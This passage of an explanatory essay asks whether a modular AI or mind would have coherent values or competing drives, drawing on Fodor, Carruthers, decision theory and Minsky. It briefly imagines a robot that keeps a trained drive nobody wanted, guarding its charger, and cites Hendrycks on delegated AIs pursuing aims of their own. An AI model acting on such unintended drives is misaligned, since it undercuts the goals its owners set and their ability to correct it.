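# Would a Modular General Intelligence Have Coherent Values or Competing Drives?

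## What modules are, and what it means for values to be coherent

A modular intelligence is a mind or machine made of parts that each do a specific job and can be changed or damaged largely one at a time. The human brain may be modular. Large AI systems may be too, either because someone designed them in pieces or because training produced specialised parts that nobody planned. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a system would have one consistent set of values, like the agents in textbook decision theory, or conflicting drives.

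A household robot might have three parts that score its possible actions, one for safety, one for thrift and one for obedience to its owner. On a cold evening, the owner asks for the guest room to be at 22 degrees by bedtime. The obedience score is highest for turning the heating up, the thrift score is highest for leaving it alone, and the safety score drops if the old heater in that room runs for long. The robot settles on 20 degrees. This one decision fits equally well with describing the robot as a single agent that makes a sensible trade-off between comfort, money and risk, or as three small agents whose competition happened to end at 20 this time.

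In *Representation and Agency* (2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that an agent needs mechanisms that trade its goals off against one another in a relatively stable way. Shea's example is a person at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends. If the person sacrifices status for food one minute and food for status the next, each action undoes the last and neither goal is achieved. A robot that turns the heating up at nine, down at half past and up again at ten has the same problem. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree and regards a good deal of incoherence as normal in people. But the more elaborate a system's machinery for choosing actions, the more ways it has to undermine itself, so on this view engineers will have to supply the coherence, by design or by training.

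Other accounts of agency don't help much in choosing between the two descriptions. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out the view of the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit that an agent needs states that represent the world, states that motivate, and a capacity to act on both. Organised collectives can meet that standard, and List (2021) counts corporations, courts and states as capable of goal-directed agency. The robot as a whole probably meets it too. Its thrift part might as well, if it keeps its own forecast of the gas bill, has a target for the bill, and can adjust the thermostat. A *subagent* is a part of a system that is itself usefully described as having goals. A *drive* is less demanding, just a standing tendency to bring about one kind of outcome, whatever the rest of the system is after. The *arbitrator* is the mechanism that turns the proposals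 of several parts into one action. In the robot it could be a weighted sum, a vote or a fixed order of priority, and which one it is matters a great deal.

### Strict and loose senses of "module"

The current use of "module" comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Fodor gave nine marks of a module, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) discusses in turn. A module in Fodor's sense deals with a narrow subject matter, switches on automatically when the right stimulus arrives, finishes in half a second or less, and produces fairly simple ("shallow") results. The rest of the mind can access those results but not the steps that produced them. The module sits in fixed neural circuitry, fails in characteristic ways after damage, and develops in children on a characteristic schedule. The ninth and central mark is *encapsulation*,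 which means that a module can use only limited information from the rest of the system while it works. Fodor required only that a module have most of the nine marks to an appreciable degree, though encapsulation is more or less essential.

The Müller-Lyer illusion illustrates encapsulation. Two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has arrowheads pointing outwards. They still look unequal after the viewer measures them and learns that they are the same length. According to Fodor, this is because the visual system has no access to the measurement. He thought the part of the mind that parses speech was similar, in that it uses the sounds and a stored grammar but nothing else the listener knows.

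Fodor held that perception and language are modular but that reasoning and decision-making are not. *Massive modularity* is the thesis that the whole mind is modular, including reasoning and decision-making. Its most thorough defender, the philosopher Peter Carruthers, argues for it from evolution, animal minds and the limits of computation. He recognized that the thesis was untenable under Fodor's definition, so he dropped the requirements of speed, shallow outputs, innateness and encapsulation, and kept the idea of an "isolable function-specific" processing system. He later dropped narrow subject matter and automatic operation as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only two requirements remain, that damage can remove a module with little effect on the others, and that a module's inner workings are closed to outside monitoring.

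The looser view retains some encapsulation. Carruthers's *Moderately massive modularity* treats it as a matter of degree and applies it to the information a module consults while working, not to the inputs that activate it. A module could accept any belief as input and still be fairly encapsulated if it consulted little else to process it.

The loose sense of "module" is the useful one for machines, since a robot has no childhood development schedule and no cortex. But it risks making "module" mean just "component", in which case every complicated thing would be modular and the thesis would be empty. The claim that one part can be lost without the others gives the thesis some content. For example, some people with brain lesions lose the ability to recognise faces but are otherwise cognitively normal. Researchers can look for the same pattern in an artificial network by *ablation*, which means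 disabling or replacing part of the network to see which abilities or behaviours suffer.

### Skill modules and motivational modules

A *skill module* performs a computation or holds knowledge, such as how to parse a sentence, without setting goals. A *motivational module* ranks outcomes or generates impulses to act, such as hunger. Carruthers's examples are a "mind-reading" module, which generates beliefs about what other people think, and a "social status" module, which generates desires for whatever would raise one's standing and that of one's kin. Whether a person acts on such a desire depends on their other desires and beliefs.

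Nearly everything about the robot's values depends on the distinction between skill modules and motivational modules. A machine could have a thousand skill modules and still have one simple goal, but two motivational modules are enough for a conflict. Encapsulation also matters more for motivational modules. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines still sees them as unequal but can disregard this, because the appearance doesn't motivate any action. A motivational module that couldn't use the rest of what the system knows would keep influencing behavior after the reason for it had gone, and something else would have to restrain it.

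The distinction is harder to draw in a working machine than in theory. Suppose the robot's hazard detector is officially a skill module that reports the probability of fire, but its makers tuned it to exaggerate because they feared fires more than false alarms. The robot will then behave as if it had an extra drive towards caution, because the detector's estimates encode its makers' preference.

An arbitrator can itself be a module. In *Practical reasoning in a modular mind*, Carruthers describes a very simple one that some animals might have. It takes the currently strongest desire, say for P, and searches for a belief of the form "if Q, then P". If the animal can do Q here and now, it does. If not, the module looks for some R that would bring about Q, and after a set number of steps without success it moves on to the next strongest desire. It never weighs one desire against another. Carruthers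 then adds mental rehearsal. The animal imagines doing Q, the imagined result goes back through all the desire-generating modules, and a further mechanism sums their responses, which can strengthen or extinguish the original desire. This second arrangement comes much closer to trading desires off against each other, though both use the same motivational modules.

How a system came to have modules also matters. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Modular Representations of Cognitive Phenomena in AI, Psychology and Neuroscience*, surveys systems whose modules were designed by engineers. In Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", a play agency competes with an eat agency for control of a child, and once play has won, block-play competes with doll-play. Rodney Brooks's robots of the 1980s had simple modules joined by wires, through which one module could suppress or overwrite another's signals.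 Bryson concludes that simple, autonomous modules tend to interfere with each other, so most such systems acquired some form of arbitration, from top-down control by a planner to schemes in which each module has a vote.

Modules can also emerge in training, as parts of a general-purpose learner become specialised. Some psychologists think children's minds become modular in this way. Engineers can tell what a designed module is supposed to promote, but they have to investigate what an emergent one promotes, and it may be unclear whether it promotes anything. Other systems are assembled from whole agents, each a complete program with its own knowledge and task. Their builders usually think of them as societies, but Bryson suspects that many of those that run on one platform with a fairly fixed design would be better regarded as single modular agents. They therefore raise the same ambiguity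 as the household robot, on a larger scale.

### Coherent values

In decision theory, an agent's values are coherent when one *utility function* can describe its preferences. This function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins with two conditions. *Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it also finds A at least as good as C. When the set of options is finite, numbers can represent the agent's ranking if and only if both conditions hold.

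Those numbers give only an order. To make them measure strength of preference, the theory uses gambles. Someone's worst holiday might be Amsterdam, with utility 0, and their best Cardiff, with utility 1. If they are indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. (Covering gambles in general requires two further conditions, independence and continuity.) Any other starting point and unit would work as well as 0 and 1, so one agent's utilities have no common scale with another's. Nor do those of the robot's parts, so a 7 for safety and a 7 for thrift are not equal until an arbitrator fixes an exchange rate.

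The usual argument for transitivity is the *money pump*. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates it with a professor in 1955 who is offered three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank seems worth giving up $500, but prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. The professor starts with A, and the dean charges $20 for each swap. The professor swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A, and so ends up with the original contract and $60 poorer. The dean can then repeat the cycle.

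This professor has two motives, rank and pay. If each step in rank were worth more than the $500 it costs, both steps together would be worth more than $1,000, so no fixed scheme that adds points for rank to points for pay could produce these preferences. The rate at which the professor trades rank for pay must change from one comparison to another, which is the instability Shea warns about.

A professor who foresaw the whole sequence could escape by taking C and refusing to trade further. Gustafsson answers with a different order of offers, in which even a professor with foresight loses money. In terms of the contracts, the dean first offers to close the matter for $20, with the professor keeping A. If the professor refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B for free, and if the professor refuses that, to swap A for C for free. The professor reasons backwards. At the last offer, the professor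 would choose C over A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the professor would choose B. That makes the opening offer a choice between B and A less $20. The professor prefers A to B even after paying $20, and so pays to keep a contract already in hand.

Any behaviour looks consistent if outcomes are described finely enough. The robot that keeps changing the thermostat, for example, may prefer a room that is warm at nine and cool at half past. Gustafsson's answer is to count two outcomes as different only where it is rational to care about the difference. Some restriction like this is needed before anyone can call a machine incoherent. Even then, coherence concerns only the form of a system's preferences, so a system devoted to wasting electricity could satisfy every condition.

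Completeness is the more doubtful condition. It requires an agent to be able to compare any two options, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. If preferring an option just means picking it when forced to choose, any agent trivially meets this condition. If it means judging that option better, many philosophers think a rational agent can have *incomplete preferences*, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor counts them as exactly equal. Adding a dollar to one side would break a tie, but an agent with a gap in its preferences may still prefer neither option. Such gaps may well be common in systems with several motivational parts, as in a committee whose members each hold a veto.

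### Three things people call incoherence

The professor's preferences contradict each other. This is a problem with how the whole agent ranks its options, and an agent with no separate parts could have it.

Conflict between parts doesn't necessarily make the whole incoherent. The robot's thrift and obedience scores conflict every winter evening, but its choices can still be consistent if the arbitrator always applies the same exchange rate between them. The whole can also be incoherent when every part is coherent. Suppose the safety part ranks three heating plans A, B, C, the thrift part ranks them B, C, A, and the obedience part ranks them C, A, B. If the arbitrator takes a majority vote on each pair, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by two to one. The robot is then open to the dean's trick, even though each part's ranking is transitive.

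In a newer usage, "incoherence" means behaviour that varies from run to run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and split the error into bias and variance. Bias is the consistent part, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the scatter between attempts. Error equals bias squared plus variance, and they defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by error. It ranges from 0, when every mistake is systematic, to 1, when the mistakes have no consistent direction.

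A score on Hägele and colleagues' measure, high or low, can't establish whether a system has competing drives. In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, RobertM points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as highly incoherent while making hardly any errors, and that a broken model which always gives the same answer would score as coherent. Someone replying on the researchers' behalf conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. One commenter noted that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, so a flawless player with a single utility function would still vary from run to run. Another distinguished such variation from conflict within a system whose parts push the world in different directions, such as a person who keeps making the same commitment and abandoning it.

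There are four main views of what a modular general intelligence would be like. It might keep several competing drives, with its behaviour depending on which one prevails at the time. The drives might compete at first and then merge into one set of preferences, because unresolved conflict wastes resources and a capable system would remove it. The parts might keep their separate goals and bargain, reaching lasting compromises without merging. Or the modules might be tools with no drives of their own, serving the goals of the whole system.

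## Arguments for and against a massively modular mind, and which apply to machines

Most arguments that a general intelligence would be modular began as arguments about people. Evolutionary psychologists, who explain mental abilities as products of natural selection, have defended massive modularity since about 1990. Carruthers's *Massively Modular Models of Mind* gives three main arguments, and the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby give another, based on the problems that early humans faced. Some of these arguments depend on facts about evolution that don't apply to any AI system, while others depend only on facts about complexity or computing, which might hold for anything that thinks.

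### Building a mind in small steps

The argument from design has three premises:

1. Biological systems are designed systems (natural selection is the designer), built up in small steps.
2. A complex system built that way has to consist of parts that can change separately.
3. The human mind is a complex biological system.

Carruthers concludes that the human mind is probably massively modular. His argument depends mostly on its second premise. If the household robot's makers could not improve its speech recognition without also altering its grip and its forecast of the gas bill, almost any change that helped one ability would damage another, and progress would stall. A mind whose abilities were all entangled would be hard to improve by natural selection for the same reason.

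The philosophers Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, reply that evolution often works with entangled parts. The genes and growth processes that give people two lungs also give them left-right symmetry, so selection can't change the number of lungs and leave everything else alone. Brains may be similar. Woodward and Cowie cite a 1995 comparison of mammals by Finlay and Darlington, in which the sizes of brain structures rose and fell together predictably across species. If that reflects a limit on how brains grow, selection could enlarge the whole brain but not just the region that helps with, say, spotting cheats. Selection also tends to reuse old parts for new jobs, as when feathers that first kept animals warm later helped them fly. Carruthers accepts this and expects modules to be "kludgy" inside. But a part with several jobs is hard to change for just one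 of them, which counts against the second premise.

*Structural flaws* (2008) argues that Carruthers's version of the argument fails as a strict deduction, because a modular mind needn't be the best kind, and the best kind needn't be the one that evolved. The paper adds that, as an argument about what is likely, it is too weak to support the sort of modularity Carruthers has in mind.

This is the easiest of the arguments to restate for machines. The philosopher Robert Wilson, in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink* (2008), notes that one can replace "biological systems" with "computational systems" in the premises, and that Carruthers credits Herbert Simon with both versions as early as 1962. Substituting "physical systems" doesn't work, because nobody designed most physical systems. Wilson concludes that the argument depends far more on design than on complexity. For an AI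 system, then, the argument depends on how its makers built it.

Some assistants combine a speech recogniser, a language model, a search engine and a calendar program. Different teams maintain these parts, and each team wants to replace its own without breaking the rest. The second premise fits such a system very well.

The argument from design fits a single trained neural network badly. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of adjustable numbers. At each step of training, an algorithm measures the error in the network's output, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly at once. If a change in one part would disrupt another, the same step or the next one can adjust the other part to suit. A genetic mutation alters one thing blindly, without coordinated changes to the rest of the organism. So a network can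 improve in small steps without having separately modifiable parts. Researchers have still found specialised circuits in language models, but the argument from design doesn't explain why they are there.

Even where the argument succeeds, it supports only replaceable parts and has no bearing on goals. For example, a calendar program that engineers can replace overnight is a skill module.

### Problems that recur for generations

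Cosmides and Tooby start from the tasks early humans faced for thousands of generations, such as finding food, choosing mates, and avoiding predators and cheats. They argue that specialised mechanisms solve problems like these more quickly and reliably than a general-purpose one, so natural selection would have produced a mind full of them.

The argument is that a general-purpose mechanism would do worse than specialized ones for two reasons. First, it has to consider too many possibilities, so an animal relying on it could be killed by a predator while still deciding what to do. Second, it has no common standard of success to learn from, because gathering food and detecting cheats have different measures of success. If the measure for choosing a mate is the number of descendants over generations, no individual can learn from experience how to choose well.

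The best-known evidence for massive modularity comes from reasoning experiments. Cosmides and Tooby found that people handle "if P, then Q" rules differently, and in some respects more reliably, when the rule concerns a social exchange, such as giving something up to receive a benefit. They inferred that people have a module for detecting cheaters. Woodward and Cowie accept the difference in performance but deny that it reveals a separate mechanism, let alone an innate or encapsulated one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who are bad at this kind of reasoning also have other social impairments, which one wouldn't expect if a dedicated module had failed.

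Richard Samuels, in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, proposes an alternative called the Library Model, in which the mind combines general-purpose reasoning with a large store of specialised information. The two models differ like two restaurants that serve the same fifty dishes, one with fifty cooks who know one dish each and the other with one good cook and a book of fifty recipes. Diners couldn't easily tell which was which. Samuels argues that Cosmides and Tooby's considerations don't favour massive modularity over the Library Model. Woodward and Cowie add that early humans lived through unstable climates and shifting social arrangements, where a mind that could learn new things quickly would have had the advantage.

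AI systems did not evolve as humans did, but their training does contain problems that recur millions of times, such as translating sentences and adding numbers, and this creates real pressure to get good at them. But the Library Model is at least as natural a description of a network that handles recipes and contract law with the same weights. Cosmides and Tooby's argument that a general learner lacks a common standard fails for machines, because developers give the network one. For example, a language model's basic training minimises a single number that measures how badly the model predicted the next piece of text, whatever the text was about.

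One part of their reasoning applies better to machines. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, stress that evolution has no foresight. A mental mechanism exists because of what it did in the past and may be useless now. Their example is sexual jealousy, which may do nothing for the well-being of the person who feels it or for anyone else. Training also reinforces what worked in the past. A robot that earned high scores in training by keeping its battery full might keep guarding its charger in a house with a socket in every room, and it would then have a drive that nobody wanted. But this could happen in a network with no modules, since it requires only that past rewards left a lasting tendency.

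Villena (2023) suggests using massive modularity to generate hypotheses but giving it up as a claim about what the mind is. With a machine, that would mean listing the tasks that training rewarded and looking for a part that performs each one. Woodward and Cowie would warn against trusting the list. By the 1940s neurophysiologists had concluded that memory was spread over the whole brain. Then surgeons removed much of both temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M. to treat severe epilepsy. H.M. still remembered much of his earlier life and could hold new information for a few seconds, but could form no new long-term memories. What had looked like one ability depended on at least two systems. Researchers can look for similar divisions in a network by removing parts of it, and can do so as often as they like because no patient is harmed.

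### Descent from animals

According to Wilson, Carruthers spends about a hundred pages on the argument from animals without stating it. In Wilson's reconstruction, animal minds are massively modular, human minds are incremental extensions of them, and so human minds are massively modular too. The evidence includes separate systems in animals for navigating, keeping track of time and number, and dealing with one another. It also includes modules that produce emotional and social motivation, so this argument bears on drives much more directly than the argument from design does.

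Wilson finds the evidence from animal minds weaker than it looks. Most of it shows only that those minds are organised, which nobody doubts, and the scientists who gathered it rarely presented it as evidence for modules in any strong sense. Even if our ancestors' minds were massively modular, ours may not be. A long series of small changes can make a modular mind non-modular even though no single one can, just as a village can become a city one house at a time. There has been time for such a series, since at least five million years separate people from the ancestors they share with other living animals.

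This argument has no counterpart in AI. A language model learns from text by people who were hungry, jealous and ambitious, and it may reproduce the behaviour that goes with those states, but it doesn't inherit the brain structures that produced the behaviour. If a machine has several drives, they must come from something other than descent.

### The cost of considering everything

The argument from computational tractability owes nothing to biology, so it ought to apply to machines if it works at all. A computation is tractable if a system can finish it with the time, energy and memory it has. The argument runs as follows:

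1. The mind works by computation.
2. All its computations must be tractable.
3. A computation is tractable only if the system performing it is cut off from at least some of the information held elsewhere.
4. So the mind consists entirely of systems that are partly encapsulated, and is probably massively modular.

A simple calculation illustrates the worry behind the third premise. Checking whether a hundred beliefs are consistent by trying every combination of true and false would involve 2^100 combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion combinations a second, the check would take about 40 trillion years, and each further belief would double the time. A person has far more than a hundred beliefs and has to decide what to do quickly.

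According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuels replies that the third premise confuses access with use. A system can have access to everything it knows without searching all of it on any one occasion, just as someone with a library card can borrow any book and still go straight to the right shelf. Tractability rules out exhaustive search, but a good rule of thumb for where to look avoids that without restricting what a system can access. In *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity* (2008), Carruthers concedes that research on simple rules of thumb undermines one of the main arguments for massive modularity, at least as philosophers usually understand the thesis, though he thinks a suitable notion of "module" can rescue it. The last step of the argument also has a gap, since a system could be partly encapsulated without being a module.

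Modules may only move the computational burden somewhere else. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, count massive modularity among three theories that make thinking tractable by shifting part of the burden away from thinking itself. Evolution, an engineer or a training run still has to find a good set of modules.

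Woodward and Cowie go further and turn the argument against massive modularity. A decision about whether to cooperate with someone can depend on almost anything a person knows, so if each module handles only a little of that information, something has to combine their results. A fixed hierarchy, in which each module passes its output up to the next, wouldn't work because human decisions are too varied for any order settled in advance. The other option is a special integrating module, which would have to determine which of the other modules matter at the moment, decide what outcome is desirable, and work out which actions would bring it about. Woodward and Cowie point out that this module would be the general-purpose centre that the theory was meant to do without, and that it would have the original problem of too much to consider.

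Defenders have two answers. H. Clark Barrett compares modules to enzymes that share a workspace, where each reacts only to the inputs that fit it, so no central system has to route information. Carruthers proposes that language combines the modules' outputs. One module might represent an object as in the corner with the long wall to the left, and another might represent it as near the red wall. The language system uses grammar to join the two into one sentence, which inner speech then makes available to all the modules. Both proposals explain how information could be combined, but they are less helpful in explaining how the integrator decides what outcome is desirable. On an ordinary evening, the robot's weighted sum of safety, thrift and obedience is simple. But if the guest arrives with a fever, setting the weights sensibly takes medical knowledge, the weather forecast and some idea of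 what the owner would say.

Current language models show that wide access to information can be computationally feasible. Most of them use an operation called attention. The text a model is working on, its context, consists of short pieces called tokens. For each token, the model scores all the earlier ones for relevance and draws information from them in proportion to their scores. A context of 1,000 tokens involves about 500,000 pairs, and one of 100,000 tokens about 5 billion. That takes a lot of computation but is feasible, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the context's length, rather than doubling with each added token as the number of possible combinations does. This differs from Samuels's solution because the model does consult everything in its context, and it makes the third premise false for at least one kind of machine. Some designs restrict attention to nearby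 or selected tokens to reduce computing costs, which is a mild form of encapsulation but doesn't divide the model into specialists.

### Fodor's unencapsulated centre

Fodor gave two reasons for thinking that decisions about what to believe can't be modular. Such decisions are *isotropic*, meaning that any belief may be relevant to any other. In his example, "in principle, our botany constrains our astronomy", if only someone could find the connection. They are also *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how well supported a belief is depends on features of the whole body of beliefs, such as its simplicity. Either property requires a system to have access to a very wide range of information. An encapsulated system lacks that access, so on Fodor's definition the systems that settle beliefs aren't modules.

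Carruthers objects that Fodor's examples come from the history of science, which is a poor guide to everyday thought. Scientists work in groups over many years, with notebooks, graphs and critics, while an ordinary person has only a few seconds and nothing to write on. The connections a scientific community can make over decades don't show that one mind routinely surveys everything it believes.

The philosophers Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny give an everyday example that is harder to set aside. Max's confederate says that he drew money from their London bank today. Max might suspect a lie because today is a public holiday there, because the city had a blackout, or because someone saw the confederate in New York at lunchtime. Almost any fact could matter. Carruthers replies that the module for reading minds needn't hold all these facts. It needs only to query the rest of the mind about whether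 the man withdrew the money. Another system supplies the fact that the banks were closed, and the mind-reading module infers that he is lying. This explains well how a narrow module could contribute to a broad judgement, but it leaves open how the query reaches the right system. Carruthers allows that a non-modular executive might direct it, but he prefers the idea that general principles of salience and relevance do so without an executive.

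The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this argument hard to resist on Fodor's own definition of a module, though Carruthers's looser definition escapes it.

Fodor also thought that processes with such wide access were bad subjects for computational modelling, and that the more global a process is, the less anyone understands it. Attention, however, is a computational process with much of that access. A remark about a public holiday on the first page of a long document can change how a language model interprets a claim about a bank on the last. Within the context, that is close to isotropy. The resemblance is weaker for knowledge stored in the model's weights during training. The model can't attend to that knowledge as it attends to text in its context, and may fail to bring up a fact that it would produce if asked directly. It is also unclear how sensitive any model is to the simplicity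 of its beliefs as a whole. And when a model sends a query to a separate search tool, the tool usually receives only the query, so the combined system can have a centre with wide access surrounded by encapsulated parts, which is roughly how Fodor pictured the human mind.

Giving a mind's central system wide access to information removes one source of stubborn drives, since a tendency there can adjust when the reason for it has gone. But parts that share information can still conflict over what to do with it. The robot's thrift and obedience parts could both have all the information about the evening and still favour different temperatures.

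### The cortex as a general learner

A different objection to massive modularity is that learning produces the brain's specialised regions. Jacob Cannell argues this in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Cannell's universal learning machine starts with a rough initial structure, an initial utility function, and a general learning algorithm, then acquires nearly all its abilities from experience.

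The main evidence comes from brains with unusual inputs. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerve pathways from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That region developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as normal. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans from 2011 showed that they process the echoes largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex. Woodward and Cowie describe similar findings for Braille in people born blind and for sign language in deaf people. Woodward and Cowie also point out that the human genome had perhaps 30,000 to 70,000 genes, on the estimates of the time, while the brain has about 10^14 connections, so genes can individually specify only a tiny fraction of the wiring. They find this argument suggestive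 but not decisive, because genes that regulate other genes allow many more combinations than the number of genes suggests.

A commenter on Cannell's essay argued for the other side, noting that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, that damage to particular regions causes particular disabilities, and that many mammals can do complicated things within hours of birth. The first two facts are weaker evidence than they seem. If the nerves from the eyes always reach the same patch of cortex, a general learner will develop vision there every time. And as Cannell answered, damage to a region will remove whatever that region has learned. The abilities of newborn animals are a better counterexample, though Cannell answers that small and short-lived species rely more on innate circuits, many of them in older parts of the brain. The ferret experiment is therefore strong evidence against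 detailed innate wiring in the cortex, but much weaker evidence against innate mechanisms elsewhere. Cannell overreaches in describing the adult mind as 99.999% cultural, since the essay gives no calculation for that figure.

The essay's one large exception to general learning is the reward machinery, which matters more for values than anything else in the essay. Cannell treats this machinery as innate and fairly complicated, with several systems involved. Babies are born with simple tastes and a simple fear response, and experience refines them until some adults enjoy coffee and beer. So Cannell rejects innate skill modules in the cortex but still holds that evolution built in several sources of motivation. He also gives the basal ganglia, a deeper set of brain structures, the job of selecting actions and routing information between regions of the cortex, which makes them something like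 an arbitrator.

The general-learner view applies to machines almost directly, because engineers build neural networks as general learners. In 2015 Cannell cited image recognition, speech and Atari games as examples. General-purpose networks have since become standard in most of the field, including language, programming and mathematics. This counts against the idea that an intelligent machine needs many hand-built modules, but modules could still form during training. In Cannell's own account of the cortex, general tissue becomes specialised through use.

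Machines differ from brains most in their rewards, because developers choose a machine's reward system. They could train the household robot on one overall score, or reward safety, thrift and obedience separately and add up the results. The second method puts several sources of motivation into training, but the trained robot won't necessarily have a separate part for each, because a network that learned to maximise the sum might represent only the sum.

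### Specialised parts and separate wills

The psychologists Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) argue in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* that the debate about massive modularity rests on a misunderstanding. They distinguish three levels of describing a mind. The intentional level describes a person who sees, wants and decides, the functional level describes only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the implementational level describes cells and chemicals. Each description can be correct, but mixing them produces nonsense, like complaining that a drawing of the vanillin molecule leaves out the taste of vanilla.

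Pietraszewski and Wertz place Fodor at the intentional level. His modules are the parts of the mind outside the control of a central "you", so it matters to him that they are automatic and sealed off. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where a module is a mechanism with a job and there is no central "you" to seal it off from. At that level, the sense of being a single self is the product of many mechanisms. Critics who hear that the mind consists entirely of modules imagine the central person removed and a crowd of inflexible little agents left behind, a "many headed monster", but Pietraszewski and Wertz say nobody was proposing this. In their view, the claim that the mind consists of evolved functions, their by-products and some noise follows directly from Darwin.

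The philosopher Jonathan Egeland disputes this diagnosis in *Making sense of the modularity debate* (2024). The diagnosis would work only if the critics all used Fodor's notion of a module and the defenders all meant only functional specialisation. Egeland shows that many people on both sides instead use "module" to mean a mechanism that deals with a narrow subject matter. Whether all mental mechanisms are narrow in this way is a substantive question that Darwin's theory leaves open, since natural selection could also have produced broad ones. The two possibilities lead to different predictions. If people have a general-purpose ability, those who do well on one kind of mental test should tend to do well on others, and they do. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that modules with shared components could produce the same pattern, so the test scores don't settle the question.

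Egeland is right that the debate has empirical content, but his criticism doesn't refute Pietraszewski and Wertz's most useful point, which is that functional specialisation doesn't by itself show that a mind contains several wills. They compare minds to digestion. The digestive system is a mechanism for processing food, the small intestine is a mechanism for absorbing nutrients, and so are the tiny projections that line it. The number of mechanisms depends on how finely one describes the job. If each specialised part were a will, the number of wills in a person would also depend on the level of description.

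Evidence about damage can lead to the same mistake. Woodward and Cowie complain that researchers often show that two abilities can fail separately and then assume that the mechanisms behind them are also encapsulated, innate and separately evolved. A well-known map of the macaque monkey's visual system shows 32 cortical areas with different specialities and 197 known links between them, about 40 percent of the possible number. Areas like these might fail separately and still exchange information constantly. The fact that a part can fail on its own is even weaker evidence that it has its own goal.

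If engineers disable a skill module in the household robot, such as the speech recogniser, the robot will misunderstand its owner but still pursue the same outcomes as before. If they disable a motivational module, such as the thrift part, the robot will understand everything it did before but will heat the guest room to 22 degrees.

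## The view that a modular intelligence would have competing drives

A mind with several motivational modules might never settle on one set of values. Its behaviour would depend on which module was strongest at the time, and each module, once in control, could undo what another had done. The best-known version of this idea is in Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, and others in psychology, evolutionary theory and AI safety have since defended it.

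### The case for competing drives

Minsky's "agents" are tiny processes, none of them intelligent, and a mind is what they do together. In one of his examples, a child playing with blocks has a Builder agent, which adds to the tower, and a Wrecker agent, which knocks it down. Wrecker needs Builder to make a tower first, but the two eventually conflict over whether to add another block or kick the tower over. Under Minsky's "principle of non-compromise", which Nygren quotes in *Glossary of Terms*, a conflict like this weakens Play, the agent in charge of both, against its own competitors. If the conflict goes on for long, another agent takes over. So a child whose game keeps going wrong suddenly feels hungry, without any central self having decided that it is time to eat.

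The psychologist Robert Kurzban reaches a similar view from natural selection. He argues in *Hypocrisy* that brains, like bodies, consist of specialised systems with different functions, some of which work at cross-purposes. In his example, one part of the brain makes a person want cheeseburgers and another makes them want to be healthy. He thinks anyone who looked at all of a person's actions over time would be certain to find inconsistencies, because those actions have several causes. His book *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2011) applies this argument to contradictory beliefs, broken moral principles and swings between patience and impulsiveness.

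In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) finds internal conflict in genomes, minds, companies and governments. In 2010 the US Department of Agriculture urged Americans to eat more cheese, to support the dairy industry, while the Food and Drug Administration urged them to eat less saturated fat, which meant less cheese. Gut bacteria help people digest food, but they can multiply out of control and cause diarrhoea when antibiotics kill their rivals. Hendrycks expects similar trouble when an AI delegates parts of its task to other AIs. The parts may not add up to the original goal, and the other AIs may have aims of their own. These analogies fit teams of separately built agents best. A circuit inside a network doesn't reproduce as bacteria do or have a career as civil servants do, and the same training process shapes both it and the rest of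 the network.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen makes a recent version of this case in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). Natural selection eliminates animals that eat poison, but an animal that spits out bitter berries survives. Its sense of taste rejects the berries before they can kill it, so Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls taste a "vicarious selector". Evolution added many more, such as pain, thirst, fear and curiosity. Each reacts to a different aspect of the situation, and no final stage combines their responses into one number. Heylighen calls the resulting inconsistency "not a bug, but a feature". Hunger may outweigh fear until a twig cracks, and then fear takes over at once. The selectors also restrain one another's extremes.

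Heylighen's version of the argument is based on computational tractability. Even chess allows roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves, far too many to check, so an agent in the real world needs many local selectors to pick out what is worth considering.

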